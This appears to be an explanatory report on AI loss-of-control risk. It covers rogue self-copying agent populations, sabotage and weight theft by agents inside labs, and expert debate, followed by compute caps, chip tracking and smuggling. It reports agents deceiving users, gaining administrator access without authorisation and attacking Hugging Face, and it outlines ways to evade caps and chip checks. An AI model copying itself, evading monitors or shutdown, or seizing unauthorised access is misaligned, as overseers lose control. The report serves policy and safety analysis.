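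Such a population seems unlikely to outpace the developers. Any software improvement it found would probably also be available to companies with much more hardware to test and use it on. The population could download each new open-weight model instead of paying to train its own. This would make it more capable over time, but it would stay behind whoever had the newest models. It could also steal a better model or more chips, at a greater risk of detection.

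The strongest reason to expect a hidden population of AI agents to catch up is that everyone else might slow down. If governments or companies paused development because their models seemed dangerous, the hidden agents would have no reason to pause too. Sceptics reply that a world able to organise such a pause could also restrict these agents' access to chips. That would limit their growth, though it might not remove every copy.

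A rogue AI population may also be dangerous without outpacing the developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control. A population that repeatedly disabled hospitals' and banks' computers could cause such a loss with a very small share of the world's chips. It would need to be good at attacking those computers, which is a different ability from paying rent or making copies.

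### Outside the laboratory or inside it

Safety researchers disagree about how dangerous it is for an AI agent to be able to survive outside its developer's control. Some worry that an agent whose copies had spread too widely to shut down might also improve itself, even moderately, leaving people to deal with a changing opponent they had already failed to remove. These researchers see the ability to survive as a sensible threshold because it is easier to test than the ability to cause a catastrophe.

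The opposing view is that survival takes fairly modest skill. Many competent engineers can rent a server, find paid work and keep software running, and none of them can take over the world. The more serious scenarios require expert hacking or research ability, so an agent might pass a survival test long before it could carry them out. Failing the test would be more informative about threats from outside than passing it, since an agent that cannot stay hidden and pay its costs is unlikely to run a large hostile operation.

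But failing that test is weak evidence about what an agent could do inside a laboratory. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* considers future systems well beyond current models but below superintelligence. Such a system could sabotage its developer's work without escaping or starting a hidden set of agents. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes sorting possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, which separates this kind of sabotage from the spread of unauthorised copies.

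An agent trusted to work inside an AI company avoids most of the limits on growth. The company pays for its chips, gives it the newest model and has reasons to run more copies. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system doing AI research could "poison" the development of its successors, which the company would then train and deploy itself. METR judged that agents inside companies could not yet sustain a robust rogue deployment. This is reassuring about hidden copies, but it does not rule out sabotage by authorized agents.

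For current systems, the greater danger therefore seems to be inside the laboratory, where access is broad and hardware is plentiful. The two dangers are connected, because an agent trusted with a developer's security systems could much more easily copy the secret weights to an outside machine.

### Whether the scenario is realistic

Expert reviews published in 2026 do not conclude that current systems could cause a full loss of control. February's *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities but judged them insufficient. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described the evidence as being about specific component capabilities. An agent's success at copying a model or getting around a monitor is evidence about only one part of the scenario. Overturning the reviews' judgement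 would require a demonstration of those parts working together against realistic defences.

Chan and colleagues are more worried about where the trend leads. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI systems may soon automate most AI research, and that each generation could then help build a better one faster. More capable systems might operate outside their developers' infrastructure, in persistent networks that are hard to contain.

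Much of this argument depends on r, the returns to research effort, which measures whether better AI adds research labour faster than new improvements become harder to find. Once research is fully automated, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r equals the average of the underlying estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after roughly 17 months.

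The estimates of r are highly uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1. They also come from years in which developers were rapidly adding compute, so some progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, evidence against a rapid acceleration would include a true value of r below 1, experiments that need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and important research tasks that resist automation. Companies hold much of the data that could settle these questions. Several co-authors work for those companies, and it would be more persuasive for the companies to publish the data than for their employees to endorse the paper.

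Some experts, including Paul Christiano, have become more worried. Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of mind carries some weight because it goes against his earlier expectations, but it is a judgement about the evidence and involves no new test.

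The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree that a highly capable AI system would readily become powerful. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people deciding how much authority to give it. A system would have to prove reliable in small roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, and ordinary measures such as monitoring and restricted permissions could limit the damage when it failed.

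The July attack is some evidence against relying on that gradual process, because the agents gained administrator access that nobody had decided to give them. It is also consistent with the view that better security would have prevented the harm. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be stronger if agents repeatedly gained lasting power despite well-run monitoring and restricted permissions. If agents became more capable for years without an increase in serious breaches, that would support their view.

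Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If an agent built on a language model learned unfamiliar kinds of work and did them reliably for months, that would be strong evidence against his view. If he is right, such agents are much less likely to disempower humanity, but a modest population of them could still spread. The growth condition requires copies to earn more than they cost and avoid removal, and an agent could do that in a narrow line of work without human-level intelligence.

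In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, and that AI systems lack the survival instinct that evolution gave animals. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that an intelligent machine will want power. It is weaker once AI systems have begun to copy themselves with variation, because selection could then favour whatever behaviour helps copies persist. If such behaviour became more common over many generations without any developer rewarding it, that would be evidence against LeCun and Zador's view.

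## Caps on the computing power used for training

An AI system would have to be far more capable than any that exists today to disempower humanity, and some researchers think governments should stop anyone from training one. They mainly propose a compute cap, which is a limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train a system. Several laws already contain a milder rule called a compute threshold. Developers who exceed the threshold take on legal duties but may continue training.

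### Why regulators count operations

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule that applies before training has to use something people can know in advance. Developers can estimate training compute from their plans. For an ordinary language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are pieces of text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it, which gives the 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

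6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only that part.

An outsider can calculate the same total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, about 4,700 of these chips would take ten weeks to train the model in the example. Training would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A company that rents out chips could notice a job of that size without learning how the model works.

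Developers also pay for compute in proportion to how much they use, so a rule based on it falls mainly on the richest developers. Compute is roughly related to capability. Models trained with more of it tend to predict text more accurately, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models that predict better tend to have broader abilities. The relationship is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models may be of little concern and some low-compute models may be dangerous. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told TribLive that the operation count was "sort of the best thing we have" for identifying dangerously capable systems.

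Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. Crossing a compute threshold would bring a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of the model would then determine which safeguards it needed. They would allow precautions based on compute alone if regulators could lift them when they proved unnecessary. A hard cap goes further by prohibiting the training run, which also prevents the tests that might have shown the model to be harmless.

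### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The example model used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, but its developer could still use 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP if it met those duties.

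American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶, but neither forbids training above it. A US Senate bill would add compulsory testing at the same level. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would test the models, and developers who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

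The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ matters less the longer a law stays in force. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 1.7 years, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that its drafters would have considered infeasible.

Lawmakers can write rules that don't depend on counting training operations. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would base audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Better algorithms would not make a revenue test obsolete, but the test could miss a small company with a very capable model.

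### Proposals for hard caps

Miotti (2023) made an early proposal in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute, and provide for emergency plans and negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban. Aguirre proposed a cap in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The strictest detailed version is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

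*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify thresholds: the three described above and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other four focus on verification.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Processing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
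| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Not specified |

The strictest cap is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low. Developers had already trained some models with more computing power than their cap allows. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Under the treaty, people could keep using both models but could not train another with that much computing power.

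The United States and China would lead the MIRI agreement, and each could veto decisions by its technical body. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of finished models, including those that existed when the agreement began. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which it calls "normally a bad idea" but necessary in this case.

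They think the halt might have to last for decades. They also concede that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction. People who think the chance is much smaller, or that a halt would do little to reduce it, have good reason to disagree.

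Aguirre's plan leaves developers far more room. It could begin with an American order barring companies from starting any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The order would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. Aguirre would also limit each trained AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the combined top speed of 101,000 H100s. According to the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, the two limits together could probably prevent a runaway superintelligence, though some powerful and dangerous systems might still be possible.

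### A ban defined by capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence in the United States based on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute its training used. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House bill generally covers systems whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy any they had not yet released.

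The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. A 3 September 2026 summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release carried by Orlando Advocate when the bill was introduced, required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity. The change matters because a system that equals people at many kinds of work seems much closer than one that surpasses them at most.

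The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Read literally, the list might cover models that companies already run, since METR recorded agents deceiving their users and the July agents attacked Hugging Face without permission. The ban's reach would largely depend on how the new department interpreted the list.

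A capability rule directly targets the danger, and a developer cannot escape it by using fewer operations. But a company may not know whether a system breaks the rule until it has finished training it, and by then the weights exist. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would also have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence. The bill uses compute for the pause, which gives it a clear threshold, and capability for the permanent ban, so that the ban covers more systems.

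Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve a company that broke the law. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors in a statement quoted by Roll Call but called for "a more measured approach".

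Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues lend this objection some support, estimating in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. The bill would make an international ban American policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

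The bill has not become law. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and it went to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee. Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, and it went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Cappelletti reported that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. HK01 reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the 3 November elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, urged the party the next day to make it a priority. According to TechRadar, Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January. Democratic control improves its chances of a hearing, but President Trump has opposed far weaker rules and could veto it.

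### How a fixed cap weakens

A cap limits operations, while the danger comes from capability, and developers keep getting more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If the yearly factor is g, the time for the requirement to fall tenfold is

ln 10 ÷ ln g years.

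With g = 3, this gives 2.3026 ÷ 1.0986, or about 2.1 years. The results for faster improvement, starting with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, are:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Time until it takes 10²⁴ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
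| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would fall within MIRI's cap in a little over four years.

The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute language models needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The 95% range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A rate of 6 is slightly above that range and 16 is far above it, so the lower rows of the table show the effect of hypothetical faster progress, not the measured trend.

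Progress may be faster than estimates based on how accurately models predict text, because that measure misses some improvements. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If a treaty organisation lowered its cap on a schedule, a similar discovery could suddenly leave the cap too high.

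Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* suggests that better software could still increase the useful work from a given amount of compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which equals MIRI's cap, the strictest limit proposed. If that rough figure is right, a training run within the cap could in principle produce a mind that learns as much as a person does. Nobody knows how to write such software, but the cap alone would not prevent it.

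### Computation that a cap can miss

The first large training run, called pre-training, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then use more compute for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. A cap on pre-training alone would let a developer stop just below the limit and add more compute in post-training.

The EU's AI Act therefore suggests counting both, along with compute used to generate training data. Heim and Koessler disagreed in 2024, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and because many different companies might fine-tune the same model. Their argument was reasonable when post-training used little compute, but it became weaker after OpenAI's o-series, introduced later that year, showed how much models could gain from reinforcement learning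 and from reasoning longer before answering.

Both main cap proposals cover post-training. Aguirre adds post-training compute to the original total, while MIRI sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. That limit is about 1.1% of the compute used to train the example model, which would be enough for the fine-tuning typical in 2024 but not for a long course of reinforcement learning.

Neither total includes the compute a finished model uses to work on a problem. A smaller model with more time to reason can sometimes do as well as a larger one that answers at once. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the amount of this running compute needed to make up for less training compute could vary from task to task, so regulators cannot simply convert one into the other. Aguirre's speed limit would restrict running compute directly, but only for very large systems.

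Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, creates a different problem. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one took 5 × 10²³, the small model by itself would be within even MIRI's cap, although much of its ability came from a run two hundred times larger. Aguirre's rule would close this loophole in principle by counting both runs, for a total of 1.005 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but an inspector would have to establish where the small model's training text came from. A company might have bought the answers through an ordinary customer account, or collected them from websites where other people had posted them.

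A developer could also divide one training run among many small sites. Sixteen H100s have a combined top speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such sites working together would take about 15 days if the connections between them caused no delay. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the hardware for all 100 sites would cost about $50 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford.

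The connections between sites would slow training considerably, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. MIRI's draft makes use of this delay. It treats chips as one cluster if they work together on a job or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, to make divided training harder. These rules would make a hundred-site run illegal and slow, but whether anyone would discover it depends on how well inspectors can track the chips.

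### What the defenders reply

Supporters of caps know that algorithms improve, and their simplest answer is to keep lowering the limit. MIRI's draft lets the parties change its thresholds, and the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill provides for a yearly adjustment. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's main cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years to keep pace.

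Such a reduction would affect more and more people, because the largest cluster that owners could keep unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore propose restricting research, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to. Inspectors would check that larger training runs used only methods on an approved list.

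Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold may also need to go up. Experience may show that models above it pose little risk, or better defences may make society less vulnerable. Cheaper chips and more efficient methods would also bring smaller organisations above the threshold, increasing costs for them and for the regulator. A law that allowed only reductions would leave no way to raise the threshold if the evidence were reassuring.

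A second reply is that research on efficiency also needs compute. Researchers test new training methods by running experiments, and some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones. A cap would prevent the final large-scale test. Past improvements in efficiency came while developers were rapidly increasing their compute, so the same rate might not continue under a cap. This is plausible, but many experiments are small enough to fit under any of the proposed caps, and a developer that could no longer build larger models would have more reason to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues also propose prohibiting this research, which suggests they do not expect the compute limit to stop it on its own.

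The most persuasive reply is that a delay is valuable even if the cap eventually fails. Effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses them, gives a rough estimate of the delay. If operations in the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 11 months. A cap that stops the growth in operations but does not slow efficiency gains would stretch this to 2.1 years, reducing progress by this measure to about 44% of its former pace.

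A lower cap also gives people more time. Efficiency gains at the historical rate would take about 6.3 years to make up the difference between Aguirre's 10²⁷ and MIRI's 10²⁴, but only about 2.5 years if efficiency grew 16-fold a year. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. The cap would only postpone the risk unless researchers used the time to find out how to make AI systems reliably accept correction, or governments used it to build the means of inspection they lack.

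### Models that already exist

A training cap limits future models but still lets people run existing ones. Scher and colleagues intend this, since they want people to keep the benefits of current AI. They also give it as a reason to act soon. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive.

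Limits on training compute can miss agents like those that have already taken resources or copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that spread across three continents in Palisade's demonstration, has 27 billion parameters. By the usual formula, its pre-training would have reached the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if it had used more than 60 trillion tokens. A model of that size can therefore fall below that threshold and far below Aguirre's cap. MIRI's cap would probably forbid training another like it, but people have already downloaded the weights.

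A better harness can also make an existing model more useful to a rogue agent without any training. MIRI's draft restricts research into methods that change a model's weights but exempts prompting and other methods that don't.

Some of the proposals extend to existing models. MIRI's limit on post-training would restrict how far developers could improve them, and the Sanders and Casar ban might cover some of them because of what they can do. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model, but it is much higher than the combined speed of the copies an escaped agent might plausibly support. A thousand copies, each on a server with eight H100s, would have a combined top speed of about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 8% of his limit. Stopping the copies would require finding the servers and shutting them down.

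## Tracking chips and cloud customers

Finding the servers a rogue agent uses, or enforcing a cap on training, requires somebody to know where the chips are and who is using them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this compute security in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because both are physical goods that few organisations can produce. Unlike an algorithm, a chip can't be copied without an extremely expensive factory.

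Between the factory and the user, several people have a chance to see where a chip is going:

| Stage | What they can observe | Who observes it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Orders for chips and for the machines that make them | Manufacturers and their governments | A designer hides the real customer, or a country builds its own industry |
| Sale and export | The buyer, the destination and the number of chips | The seller and the export office | A front company resells the chips |
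| Register | The declared location and user of each chip | A government agency | An owner moves chips without reporting it |
| Location check | How quickly a chip answers a signal | The chip company or an agency | Somebody steals the chip's secret key |
| Inspection | The chips in the building | Inspectors | The owner displays fakes |
| Rental | The customer's identity and the amount rented | The cloud company | The customer uses a false or stolen identity |

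The United States already has parts of this system. It built them mainly to keep chips away from China, so they are better suited to catching a government or a large company than an AI agent.

### Manufacture and export

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from a few suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China's production is small by comparison. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. The testimony argues for strict controls, but even if Huawei's output is several times the estimate, rules that bind a handful of companies would still cover most new chips.

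That could change if China learned to make more of its own chips. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press American allies to stop selling China the machines it needs to make them. Chip factories also have to watch for disguised orders. A November 2026 Commerce Department rule makes it harder for a factory to treat an advanced chip as unrestricted when the designer lacks American approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

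Sellers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of resale. The department can still approve sales that require a licence. In January 2026 it began considering sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the policy could permit up to a million of them. Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

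### Registers, location checks and inspections

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, a seller would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could skip the application if they reported every resale or move. This would give officials a register of where each chip is supposed to be, which they could compare with what they find.

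The US Chip Security Act would create part of such a register. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of newer chips to China for at least 18 months. The three bills had changed little in the final negotiations (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

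*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add a June version of the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose on-site inspections, statements from a trusted company, location signals or some other reliable method. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States or to chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres. The department would not have to require a kill switch, or a geofence that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

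A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

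The smuggler could instead copy the chip's secret key to a machine in Singapore and let that machine answer, so the check works only if the key is protected. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the check to locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is precise enough to rule out China in this example but not to distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Malaysia.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia then announced that it would require specialist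 AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it does not show that the software would stop a determined smuggler.

Inspectors can count chips directly if the owner does not deceive them. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give owners time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and a surprise visit would cost little more than a scheduled one. Hendrycks and colleagues would add tamper-evident cameras so that inspectors could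 see whether declared chips stayed in place between visits.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled up for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25% and a million at 10%. Epoch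 AI considered that whole range of rates plausible and used a median of 25%. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method is based on sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise them. It multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the estimated sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000 chips.

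| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about dealers. Epoch AI also combined two methods to get a narrower range than either gave alone, although some of the same shipments probably appear in both sets of evidence. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch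 AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI used. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Comparing imports with installed chips revealed the discrepancy, but only after the chips were gone.

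### Renting instead of buying

These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until recently. The November rule now requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s. The same limit applies to companies based in other countries under an American arms embargo.

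Suppliers must ask data centres whether such companies own or control any of their customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), refusing to answer counts as a warning sign. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

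This is the closest the new American controls come to an identity rule for cloud providers, but it does not require them to verify every customer. It also allows a lot of computing below the limit. At half their top speed, 750 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 days, enough to reach the strictest proposed training cap. Data centres that share work count together, but a customer could still rent from several unconnected ones.

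*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer identity checks or something similar, the American government cannot know how China uses compute or gets around existing rules.

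### Checking what a cluster is doing

A government that knows where a cluster is and who rents it still doesn't know whether the chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest programming chips to connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would stop owners from secretly assembling a large cluster. Chips could also require authorisation to switch from running models to training them. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that let a chip prove its software is unaltered, and chip companies could adapt these through updates without redesigning the hardware.

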